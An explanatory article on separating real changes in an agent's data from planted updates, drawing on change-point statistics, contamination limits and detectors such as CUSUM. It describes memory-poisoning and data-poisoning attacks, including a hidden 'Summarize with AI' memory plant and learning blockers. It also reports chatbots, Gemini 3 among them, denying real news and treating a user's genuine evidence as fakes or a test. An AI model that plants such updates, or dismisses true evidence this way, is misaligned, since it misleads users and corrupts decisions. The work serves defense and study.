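# Telling real change from planted updates in agents that keep learning

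## Two ways to be wrong about new information

A continually learning agent is an AI system that keeps changing its estimates, stored memories or model weights after deployment. It has to revise its beliefs when the world changes, but keep them when somebody feeds it false data in order to change them. The two situations can look much the same to the agent. People who design or audit these agents borrow from change-point detection (statistical methods for detecting shifts in a data stream), robust statistics (estimation when some of the data are corrupt) and Bayesian reasoning about unreliable sources.

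One way to fail is to miss a real change. On the morning of January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked several chatbots, in their free default versions, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT's reply included "That didn't happen", and the search service Perplexity attributed any such reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, according to excerpts from WIRED's article in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted the same day, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

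WIRED blamed the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got the correct answer, because this time the system searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus found the error gone within a couple of hours and suspects a patch. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a web search would have given the right answer. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computation and may have relied on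 stale data. If so, a guard against dishonest input contributed to a false denial of real news.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the opposite error. A finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and the button secretly adds to the assistant's memory a claim that one cloud provider is the best. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that provider, and the company commits millions to a contract.

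A model can hold on to an outdated belief even when shown evidence against it. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, reported that the model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he gave it articles and images, it called them fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. It accepted the date only after he switched on the web search tool, which he had forgotten to do. In his account, reprinted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he adds the caveat that he thinks he had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

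In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that the model's visible reasoning treated her factual newsletter as fiction, even though the system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. About three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described reasoning that mistook real search results for satire or simulation, although the final answers were nearly always reasonable. Both are individual users' reports, not measurements. Blair suspects that too much training on tests taught the model to expect them, and a commenter on the later post wondered whether the behavior was a side effect of training against malicious instructions, but nobody has shown that either explanation is correct.

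### Where an agent can learn

Research on continual learning used to focus almost entirely on model weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how learning has since spread to places outside the model. Three places where learning is stored matter for telling real changes from planted ones: running estimates, a memory store, and the weights.

A running estimate is a number that the agent revises with each observation, such as the usual delivery time of a supplier. A common rule is

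new estimate = old estimate + α × (observation − old estimate),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed. Take α = 0.1 and an estimate of 10 days, and suppose that deliveries now take 20. After one delivery the estimate is 11, after seven it is a little over 15, and after 22 it is about 19. If observations arrive every second, the whole adjustment takes less than half a minute. A single false observation of 20 also moves the estimate from 10 to 11, and the effect then fades as honest observations come in.

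A memory store holds text or records that a language-model agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. There is no averaging, so a single new entry can have its full effect the next time the agent retrieves it, which may be a minute or a month later. The 2026 survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that people can revise individual entries or keep versions of them. It also finds that stale and conflicting entries make retrieval noisier as the store grows, and that current agents do not reliably combine updating with selective forgetting.

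Weights are the numbers inside the neural network. They usually change last, because someone has to collect data and run training first, though some experimental methods adjust a few weights while the model is in use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from UC Berkeley and elsewhere, imitates these periodic updates by training a model on facts that changed from one Wikipedia snapshot to the next, using four snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. Weights also generally seem to be the hardest place to remove information from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that once training has spread an experience across the weights, tracing its source or deleting it is much harder than in an external store.

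That survey also counts the text in the model's context and the model's internal working state as kinds of memory. Most of this is lost when the session ends, unless the agent saves it somewhere more durable.

### Whether the data changed, and why

Four terms need fixing.

- A *regime change* is a real and lasting change in the process that produces the agent's data. The moment at which the distribution of the data changes is the *change point*. Specialists in data streams usually speak of "concept drift".
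- A *planted update*, or injection, is false data that an adversary places so that the agent learns from it.
- *Poisoning* means corrupting what a system learns from, as opposed to fooling it once. It includes planting new data and tampering with data already there, for instance by swapping the labels on genuine examples. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes a security analyst on the difference: the effect of a trick played during a conversation typically disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may guide the assistant weeks later.
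- An *outlier* is a single observation far from the others that signals no lasting change, such as one absurd reading from a good thermometer.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes sudden, incremental and gradual regime changes. In a sudden change, every observation from some moment on follows the new pattern. In an incremental change, the data pass through a series of intermediate states. In a gradual change, the old and new patterns alternate, with the old one appearing less and less often. A gradual change therefore looks like a few outliers at first, and an agent that discards outliers will notice it late.

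The right response also depends on the kind of change. For slow trends, such as those in companies' yearly financial filings, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* recommends keeping the structure that persists from year to year and ignoring the rest. When a single fact changes, the agent should rewrite that one belief and leave the others unchanged.

An agent can tell whether its data have changed by comparing a recent batch with an older one. That comparison doesn't show why they changed, and the cause could be a regime change, an adversary or a broken instrument. Korycki and Krawczyk found that the detectors of their day checked only whether the data had changed. Those detectors raised a signal when new data differed from old by more than some threshold, so they reacted to real and adversarial changes in the same way. A real change can also occur without setting off a detector,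 because an adversary can feed in data that contradict the change and so slow or cancel the agent's adaptation.

The news from Venezuela shows that the two questions can be hard to separate. The capture of Nicolás Maduro was real, but forged photographs of him under armed guard at an airfield spread on social media. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, traced some of them to Google's AI tools through their watermarks. An agent would have been wrong to dismiss the event because the photographs were fake, or to accept the photographs because the event was real.

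### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability of one hypothesis with that of another. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds describe the belief before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

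Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers, and one supplier in ten changes its bank in a given year. A letter arrives with new account details for one of them. Of the suppliers that change banks, 90 percent send such a letter. A fraudster sends a false one for 5 percent of the suppliers that do not change. The prior odds of a change are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 90/5 = 18, so the posterior odds are 1/9 × 18, or 2 to 1 in favor of a real change.

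Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 suppliers, 100 change banks, and 90 of those send letters. Fraudsters send letters in the names of 45 of the other 900. Even with a ratio of 18, 45 of the 135 letters, or one in three, direct the money to a thief, because few suppliers change banks.

An adversary can raise the 5 percent figure. If forging letters becomes easy and false ones arrive for 30 percent of the unchanged suppliers, the ratio falls to 3 and the posterior odds to 1 to 3. A letter with the same wording is then weaker evidence, because its value depends on how often such a letter would arrive if nothing had changed.

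More evidence multiplies the odds again. If the odds are 2 to 1, a phone call that confirms the new account, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise them to 40 to 1. But that ratio depends on what the agent already knows. If the phone number came from the letter, a fraudster who sent the letter would also confirm the account, so the call adds almost no evidence.

Likelihood ratios can explain Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3, though nobody knows whether the network computed anything like them. If convincing articles are about as likely when the user is playing a trick as when it really is 2025, each further article has a likelihood ratio near 1, and even a hundred barely change the odds. Results from the model's own search are harder for a user to fake, so their ratio is higher.

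### Refusing everything, accepting everything

An agent that refuses every update behaves as if all new evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1. No adversary can plant anything in it after release, but every real change leaves it with another false belief. If one percent of its stored facts go out of date each month, about 11 percent are wrong after a year. In some settings, facts go out of date much faster. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when models needed updating every day, and warn that a learner which treats all unfamiliar data as corrupt cannot adapt at all.

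*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to rewrite an outdated belief "catastrophic memorizing", in contrast to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old knowledge. Among the methods it compares, those that train a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs accumulated knowledge steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts. Online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards for its own attempts, adapted best to changed facts but was also sensitive to noisy rewards.

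An adversary may even want the agent to refuse new information. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study learning blockers, attacks that use poisoned training data to stop a continually learning network from acquiring new knowledge. These attacks are hard to notice because they can target later rounds of training, whose data the model has not yet seen. A designer who counts only the false beliefs a network gains would rate a blocked network as safe.

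An agent that accepts every update in effect gives each new item an infinite likelihood ratio. BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested consumer AI products for this habit, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published a page on his little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. They may only have been looking up the page each time, but an agent with the same habit and a memory store would keep what it read. A colleague at Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the AI products did not adopt it. Germain guesses that this was because several pages carried his claim by then, including a BBC article that called it untrue.

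An agent that adapts to everything wastes resources even if it forms no lasting false beliefs. Korycki and Krawczyk note that computing time goes into needless retraining, and that money and human experts' time go into labeling planted examples that look new and informative.

Choosing an intermediate speed trades one error against the other. In the formula for a running estimate, the estimate never changes when α = 0 and equals the latest observation when α = 1. At α = 0.1, the agent needs 22 observations to cover nine tenths of a real change, and an adversary can move it just as far with 22 false observations in a row. At α = 0.01, both figures rise to about 230, so the adversary needs about ten times as many false observations, but the agent also needs about ten times as many observations to catch up with a real change. To do better on both counts, the agent has to use something that differs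 between real and false observations, such as where they came from or how hard they would be to fake.

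## What no test on the data alone can tell apart

Before looking for such a difference, a designer has to write down what may change in the world and which data an adversary could control. For the adversary's part, statisticians have a standard model, which Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. In the *Huber contamination model*, each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)F + εH.

F is the distribution of honest data, and H is the distribution of the adversary's data. The adversary knows F and can choose any H. The *contamination rate* ε is the probability that an observation comes from the adversary. At ε = 0.05, about one observation in twenty is false, and the agent is not told which. H might produce a handful of absurd values or a coherent false pattern, as in the "concept-based" attacks that Korycki and Krawczyk describe.

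In Huber's version H never changes, so the adversary is too weak for the present purpose. If the honest data change from F to G while ε and H stay the same, the mixture changes by (1 − ε) times the difference between F and G, and an agent with enough data would notice. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, therefore let H differ at every step and treat ε as an upper limit on the adversary's share. The adversary can then plant nothing for months, start planting on a chosen day, or reverse direction at the moment of a real change. Li and Yu consider adversaries that aim to hide a true change, create a false one, or make a change harder to date.

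### Two situations with the same data

Suppose an agent records only whether each price quote is above or below $10. In the old regime, five out of eight honest quotes are below $10, and in the new regime three out of eight are. The adversary controls 20 percent of the stream, so of 1,000 quotes, about 800 are honest and 200 are planted.

If prices have not changed, 500 honest quotes are low and 300 are high. The adversary plants 200 high quotes, so the agent sees 500 of each. If prices have changed, 300 honest quotes are low and 500 are high. The adversary plants 200 low quotes, and the agent again sees 500 of each. In both cases, every quote is equally likely to be high or low, so every possible sequence of quotes has the same probability whether or not prices have changed. No calculation on the quotes alone can therefore do better than guessing at whether they have.

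An adversary can hide a real price rise this way by planting high quotes before it and low quotes after it, so that half the quotes in the stream are low throughout. It can also fake a rise by planting nothing at first and then planting high quotes, which lowers the share of low quotes from five eighths to a half. The agent would see the same fall if prices had really risen and an adversary had begun planting low quotes to mask the rise.

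The general limit depends on the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the example it is 5/8 − 3/8 = 1/4. If the distributions are drawn as curves, it is the area that lies under one curve but not under the other. Call the curves f and g and the distance d. The adversary can make f and g yield identical data as follows.

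1. Take the higher of the two curves at every point. The area under this outline is 1 + d, which is all of f plus the part of g that sticks out.
2. Divide by 1 + d, so that the area is 1 and the outline becomes a probability distribution. Call it m.
3. The adversary can only add data, so it can turn f into m only if m is at least (1 − ε)f everywhere. Where f is the higher curve, m equals f/(1 + d), so the condition is 1/(1 + d) ≥ 1 − ε. The condition for g is the same.
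4. Rearranging gives d ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

Beyond a distance of ε/(1 − ε), the adversary can't make the two distributions produce the same data, because the honest parts of the two mixtures differ by (1 − ε)d and the planted parts can offset a difference of at most ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) contains a short proof that any two distributions at exactly the limiting distance can produce the same data. In the price example, the limit is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so the adversary had just enough quotes.

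For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and means δ apart, the distance is d = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Solving d = ε/(1 − ε) for δ gives the largest shift in the mean that an adversary can hide or fake forever.

| Contamination rate ε | ε/(1 − ε) | Largest shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.13 |
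| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.429 | 1.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.667 | 1.93 |
| 0.50 | 1 | no limit |

For small ε, the shift is about 2.5 times ε standard deviations. An adversary that can delete honest observations as well as add false ones can hide a shift twice as large, according to *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*. At a rate of 5 percent, that is about 0.25 standard deviations.

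### Why more data do not help

A larger sample helps the agent estimate the mixture m more precisely, but it can't show whether the change was real, because m is the same either way. The average of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1 has a typical random error of 0.1, and with a million observations the error falls to 0.001.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) show in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that the best possible method for estimating the mean of normal data has a squared error of the order of 1/n or ε², whichever is larger, where n is the number of observations and ε is the fraction that are false. False data become the main source of error once ε exceeds about 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, that is 1 percent, or 100 planted records. Beyond that point, more data help only if they lower ε, for example when the adversary can plant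 at most 100 records a month. A comparable limit holds for models that keep training on partly false data.

At ε = 1/2, the adversary can hide or fake any change by mixing the honest data half and half with an imitation of the other regime. The mixture is the same whichever regime is real, so Li and Yu assume that ε is below 1/2. Even for enormous jumps, their lower bound on the error in dating the change is about a hundred times as large at ε = 0.49 as at ε = 0.4.

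### When the designer knows only the variance

The figures in the table depend on knowing that honest data follow a bell curve. Li and Yu ask what is possible when the designer knows only that the variance is at most σ². They consider a record of n observations in which the mean jumps by at least κ at each change, and the shortest stretch between changes has L observations. A method is *consistent* if, as the record grows, it finds the right number of changes and the errors in their dates shrink relative to the length of the record. Li and Yu prove that no method is consistent in every case when κ is below the order of

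σ × √max(ε, log(n)/L).

The larger of the two terms sets the limit on what the agent can do. With n = 10,000 and L = 1,000, log(n)/L is about 0.009. If ε is well below 1 percent, ordinary noise sets the limit, and the problem is about as hard as with no adversary. If ε is well above 1 percent, the limit is of the order of σ√ε, and longer stretches between changes do not lower it further. With L = 100, the threshold for ε is roughly 9 percent. A given amount of false data therefore harms an agent less in a fast-changing environment, because noise already hides the smaller changes. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out constants. Li and Yu also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit in some settings.

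For small ε, √ε is much larger than ε, so an adversary can hide more when the designer knows less. A construction from Li and Yu's proof, applied here to delivery times, shows how. A supplier is always on time, but an adversary controls 5 percent of the delivery records (ε = 0.05) and makes them show false delays of 20 days. Then the supplier gets worse, and 5 percent of its real deliveries arrive 20 days late. The adversary now plants records with the same mix as the real ones, so 5 percent of all records show a 20-day delay both before and after the change. The true average delay has risen from zero to one day, or 0.23 standard deviations, and the agent cannot detect it. For normal data, the limit at the same ε was 0.13. At ε = 0.01 the two figures are 0.10 and 0.03, which is a larger ratio.

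The trick works because a 20-day delay is believable. If the designer knew that honest delays never exceed three days, the agent could discard the false records. The largest jump that can be hidden therefore depends on the *tails* of the honest distribution, meaning how often honest data take extreme values. Cutting ε to a hundredth of its value cuts that jump to about a hundredth when the data are normal, but only to about a tenth when all that is known is a limit on the variance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, find a similar dependence on the tails for detectors that process data as they arrive.

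### What lies outside the stream

All of this assumes that the agent sees only the values in the stream. In practice, it can often get other information.

- It may know where each observation came from. If all the planted quotes come from two accounts, the agent can look at each account separately, and the honest accounts will show a real change undiluted. This fails if the adversary can forge the origin.
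- It may have an independent channel, such as a commodity exchange's price feed. The adversary would have to falsify both channels in a consistent way.
- Someone can make a trusted check, for example by phoning a supplier on a number already on file. Even a few observations that are certainly honest differ between the two situations.
- Later outcomes may settle the matter. A seller who quotes a false price either honors it when the order arrives or doesn't. The drawback is the wait.

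A system must use at least one of these to separate real changes from planted ones below the limit. Above the limit, the stream may be enough, but only if the designer already has a value for ε and some knowledge of the tails. Li and Yu point out that nobody can estimate ε from the data when H is unrestricted. Planted observations that imitate honest ones can't be distinguished from them. So even a guarantee that seems to rest on data alone includes a judgment about who can write to the stream.

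The limit assumes a very capable adversary. To match the two mixtures exactly, the adversary has to know both regimes and the moment of the change, and to hide a change it must already have been planting data. Cruder attacks leave evidence. In one simulation, Li and Yu hide a jump of 1.5 standard deviations, far more than the 0.64 in the table, with 20 percent false data. They plant values of 3.75 before the jump and −2.25 after it, which keeps the overall average at 0.75. A detector that compares plain averages would miss the jump, but a histogram would show the cluster of false values moving from one side to the other. The limit rules out guarantees against the worst adversary, but it isn't evidence that real attackers usually reach it.

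Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, propose a defense that relies on hiding information from the attacker. The attacker probes a classifier, such as one that screens for malicious activity, and shapes its inputs to get past. If it learns enough to imitate legitimate data perfectly, retraining on the same features is useless, and people have to collect new features. To prevent this, the defense splits the features between two models and lets only one answer queries. The attacker can't learn from those answers how the other model's features matter, so it tends to get them wrong. When the two models start to disagree more often, the system asks human experts to label a batch of data to check whether an attack is under way. On average it needed labels for less than 6 percent of the data. The second model protects the system only while it stays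 hidden, but an honest expert's labels remain good evidence even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

### Filling in the model for one agent

Suppose a company's agent buys copper fittings on an online marketplace, where 40 sellers each post one quote a day. The designer's written statement might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What do honest data look like? | Quotes average about $100 with a standard deviation of $5, and past paid invoices suggest a roughly normal distribution |
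| What may change? | The average price, with at least 25 days (1,000 quotes) between changes |
| What can the adversary write? | The quotes of two seller accounts out of 40, so ε = 0.05 |
| What can it not do? | Delete or alter other sellers' quotes, post more than one quote per account per day, or touch the company's invoices |
| What does it know? | All past prices and the agent's detection method |
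| What evidence lies outside the stream? | Account identities, the copper price on an exchange, test purchases, final invoices |

With these entries, the adversary can hide or fake a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, or about $0.66 per fitting. On 100,000 fittings a year, that is $66,000.

Without the limit of one quote per account per day, a single account could post as many quotes as all the honest sellers together, and ε would reach one half. The limit also spreads the adversary's share evenly over time. Li and Yu warn that an adversary free to bunch its data could put its whole share next to a real change and shift the apparent date by that many observations. If opening an account is cheap, the adversary may have more than two. With eight accounts out of 40, ε is 0.2 and the hidden shift grows to $3.19.

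The designer should also count accidents in ε, since a garbled record can do the same damage as a planted one. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies Huber's model to panels of language models that grade answers. It found that, on average across 13 models, 0.6 percent of grades were unreadable on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another, but the smallest model reached 33 percent on multilingual prompts. If a language model reads the sellers' quotes and gets 2 percent of them wrong, ε in the example rises from 5 to about 7 percent, and the hidden shift rises from $0.66 to more than $0.90.

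The statement also helps the company decide how many trusted checks to pay for. Suppose the price in a test purchase is always honest and varies as much as an honest quote. To tell an unchanged average from one that has moved by $0.66, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, the company needs about 620 test purchases. For a shift of $3.19, it needs 27. With two hostile accounts (the $0.66 case), accepting the uncertainty may be cheaper than resolving it. With eight (the $3.19 case), the possible loss is almost five times as large, and the checks cost less than a twentieth as much.

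## Setting an alarm for change

Once a designer has written down what may change, the agent needs a rule for deciding after each observation whether to declare a change. The classical theory of *sequential change detection* assumes that nobody has faked or altered the data, so chance is the only source of error.

A change detector's *average run length* is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes, and its *detection delay* is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both, so making false alarms rarer also slows detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with simulated data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the detector took 60 observations to detect the change. With a threshold of 1, it would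 have detected the change sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### CUSUM, step by step

In the copper fittings example, honest quotes average $100 with a standard deviation of $5, so subtracting 100 and dividing by 5 turns them into normal data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average price rises to $105, the rescaled mean rises from 0 to 1.

The standard rule for catching such a move is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps one running total that starts at zero.

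1. Take the likelihood ratio of the new observation x, for a mean of 1 against a mean of 0. For normal data this is e^(x − 0.5), so its logarithm is x − 0.5.
2. Add x − 0.5 to the total.
3. If the total is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total has reached a threshold h.

In the following run, the mean moves after the fourth quote.

| Quote | x | x − 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
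| $102.00 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| $95.50 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| $106.00 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $100.50 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| $108.00 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| $103.50 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| $110.50 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| $101.50 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| $107.50 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Before the change, each observation adds −0.5 on average, and afterwards each adds +0.5. Without the reset, 1,000 observations before the change would bring the total down to about −500, and it would take about another 1,000 after the change to bring it back to zero. With the reset, the total is always the log likelihood ratio for the most favorable starting date, so the last time it was zero is an estimate of when the change happened. Here the estimate is two quotes too early.

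### What a stricter threshold costs

A threshold of h = ln(γ) guarantees an average run length of at least γ. For γ = 10,000, the threshold is about 9.2. The company receives 40 quotes a day, so false alarms come at least 250 days apart on average. After a real change, the total climbs by about 0.5 per quote and reaches 9.2 after about 18 quotes, or less than half a day.

In general the delay is roughly ln(γ)/D, where D is the average log likelihood ratio of an observation after the change (the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*). For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that shifts by δ, D = δ²/2.

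| Guaranteed average run length | Threshold h | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18 | 74 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 28 | 111 |

At a shift of 1, making the guarantee ten times as strong adds fewer than five observations to the delay. Halving the shift, however, quadruples the delay. A shift of 0.1, or 50 cents per fitting, takes about 1,840 quotes to detect at γ = 10,000, which is 46 days.

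CUSUM is fast because it keeps a running total. An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each observation separately. For an average run length of 10,000, its alarm threshold must be 3.72, and only about one observation in 300 exceeds that after the mean has moved to 1.

The guarantee is also conservative. By a standard approximation, the true average run length at h = 9.2 is about 64,000. A designer who trusted the bell-curve assumption could lower h to about 7.4, which gives a true average run length of 10,000 and a delay of about 15.

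The rule depends on the size of shift it was built for. If the mean moves only to 0.4, the average step is still negative (−0.1), so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of high readings. A designer should build the rule around the smallest change worth reacting to, or use a version that tries every size of shift and keeps the best fit. Xie and colleagues note that this version usually has to go back over old data at every step, so in practice people limit it to a recent window.

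### Why CUSUM is hard to beat

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible date of change, so *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) compares rules by their worst case. Among rules with an average run length of at least γ, the best by this criterion is the one with the smallest average delay when the date of the change and the observations before it are as unfavorable as possible. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change comes.

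Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) proved an exact version in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. If CUSUM's threshold makes its average run length exactly γ, no rule with an average run length of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay.

The proof requires independent observations and full knowledge of both distributions. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls Lorden's criterion overly pessimistic, because the observations that make a change hardest to detect rarely come just before one. For an agent with adversaries, the criterion is too optimistic in another way, because it considers the worst case only for observations before the change and assumes that every later observation is a genuine draw from the new distribution.

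### Keeping a probability for every possible date

CUSUM signals only whether a change has occurred. A learning agent also needs to know which of its old data still apply. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method for this. The method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change, by assigning a probability to each possible value.

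The designer supplies a *hazard rate*, the probability that a change happens at the next step. If changes are equally likely at any time and come every λ observations on average, the hazard rate is 1/λ. When an observation arrives, the agent computes how probable it was under each run length, using only the data from that run. It multiplies each run length's weight by the result. It then moves a share 1/λ of all the weight to run length zero, moves the remaining weight at each run length to the next length up, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

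Suppose the agent has a long record of quotes around $100 and then receives two quotes of $115 in a row (x = 3). Before seeing any data from a new regime, it expects the new average to be around $100, with a standard deviation of $15. The first $115 quote is about 18 times more probable if a new run has just begun than if the old one continues. The second is about 64 times more probable, because another quote near $115 is likely if a new run opened at that price. With λ = 250, the probability of a recent change rises from 0.4 percent to about 7 percent after the first quote and about 83 percent after the second. With λ = 10,000, it reaches only about 10 percent after both quotes.

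The hazard rate thus serves as the prior in Bayes' rule, and its value matters a good deal. Adams and MacKay chose λ = 250 for measurements from a drilled well and for daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and λ = 1,000 for weekly counts of British mining disasters. For the fittings, the designer's statement implies at least 1,000 quotes between changes, so λ should be well above 1,000.

The agent's forecast is an average over the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. When the evidence for a change is strong, old data drop out of the forecast almost at once, whereas a running estimate with a fixed α always discounts them at the same rate. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies this method to an agent that chooses between options whose rewards switch without notice. The list of run lengths grows with the record, and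 so does the computation needed. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is tiny, such as one in 10,000.

If the agent also needs an alarm, it can raise one when the probability of a change crosses a threshold. Albert Shiryaev proved in the 1960s that this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm, if the prior and both distributions are right.

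### Alarms without a full model

The formula behind real data is rarely known, so *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) uses a much weaker description of the data before the change, such as "the average is at most 0.3". The method is based on betting, as explained in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). A gambler who doubts a hypothesis bets against it at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, no matter when the gambler stops. A growing fortune is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

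Nobody knows when a change will come, so the gambler bets a new dollar before every observation and keeps betting all earlier winnings. The total fortune is an *e-detector*, and the agent raises the alarm when it reaches $10,000. This makes false alarms rare. If nothing has changed, the fortune at the moment of the alarm is on average no larger than the number of dollars staked, which is the number of observations. But that fortune is at least $10,000, so the average number of observations before an alarm must be at least 10,000. The same argument gives the CUSUM threshold, because CUSUM follows only the most successful dollar, and one dollar's winnings can't exceed the total.

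Suppose that on average at most 30 percent of each order arrives late. If x is the late share of an order, each order multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + (x − 0.3). Before the change, this factor averages at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. The orders need not be independent, as long as the expected late share of each order, given everything that came before, is at most 30 percent. If orders arrive either wholly late or wholly on time, and half of them start to come late, the alarm follows after roughly 100 orders.

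Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the point difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the old average was −1 or lower. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team.

The designer still has to specify which side of the line is "old". *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes that requirement. Its method runs a separate set of bets against every regime that could have held throughout, and raises the alarm only when all of these sets have won enough, which means that no single unchanging regime explains the whole record.

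They tested it on the same move from 0 to 1, which came after 500 observations, with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000. The method was given the variance but neither mean. Its average delay was 17.3 observations, against 28.5 for an earlier method. The formula ln(γ)/D gives 13.8 for a detector given both means, so with 500 old observations to learn from, not having the means added three or four observations to the delay. The added delay would be longer with far fewer observations before the change, since a stream that changes almost at once looks like one that has always had the new mean.

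### Rare false alarms, or none

With an average run length of 10,000, a false alarm can still come well before the 10,000th observation. The waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, according to Xie and colleagues. If the true average is 10,000, an agent therefore has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations, 63 percent within 10,000 and over 99 percent within 50,000.

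A stricter standard limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. The gambler can meet it by spreading a single dollar over all future starting dates instead of staking a new dollar each time. The fortune then averages at most $1 under the old regime, and the chance that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1 percent. But the stakes for late dates have to be tiny, so they take longer to grow. In the 0-to-1 example, the delay for a change after T observations is roughly (ln(100) + ln(T))/0.5, leaving out terms that grow more slowly. The delay is about 23 observations when T is 1,000 and 37 when T is a million.

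The strict standard can also make the agent miss changes altogether. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit for detectors that know neither regime in advance. If the permitted chance of a false alarm is one in a million and the mean moves from 0 to 1 after the fifth observation, such a detector has at most a 23 percent chance of ever detecting the change.

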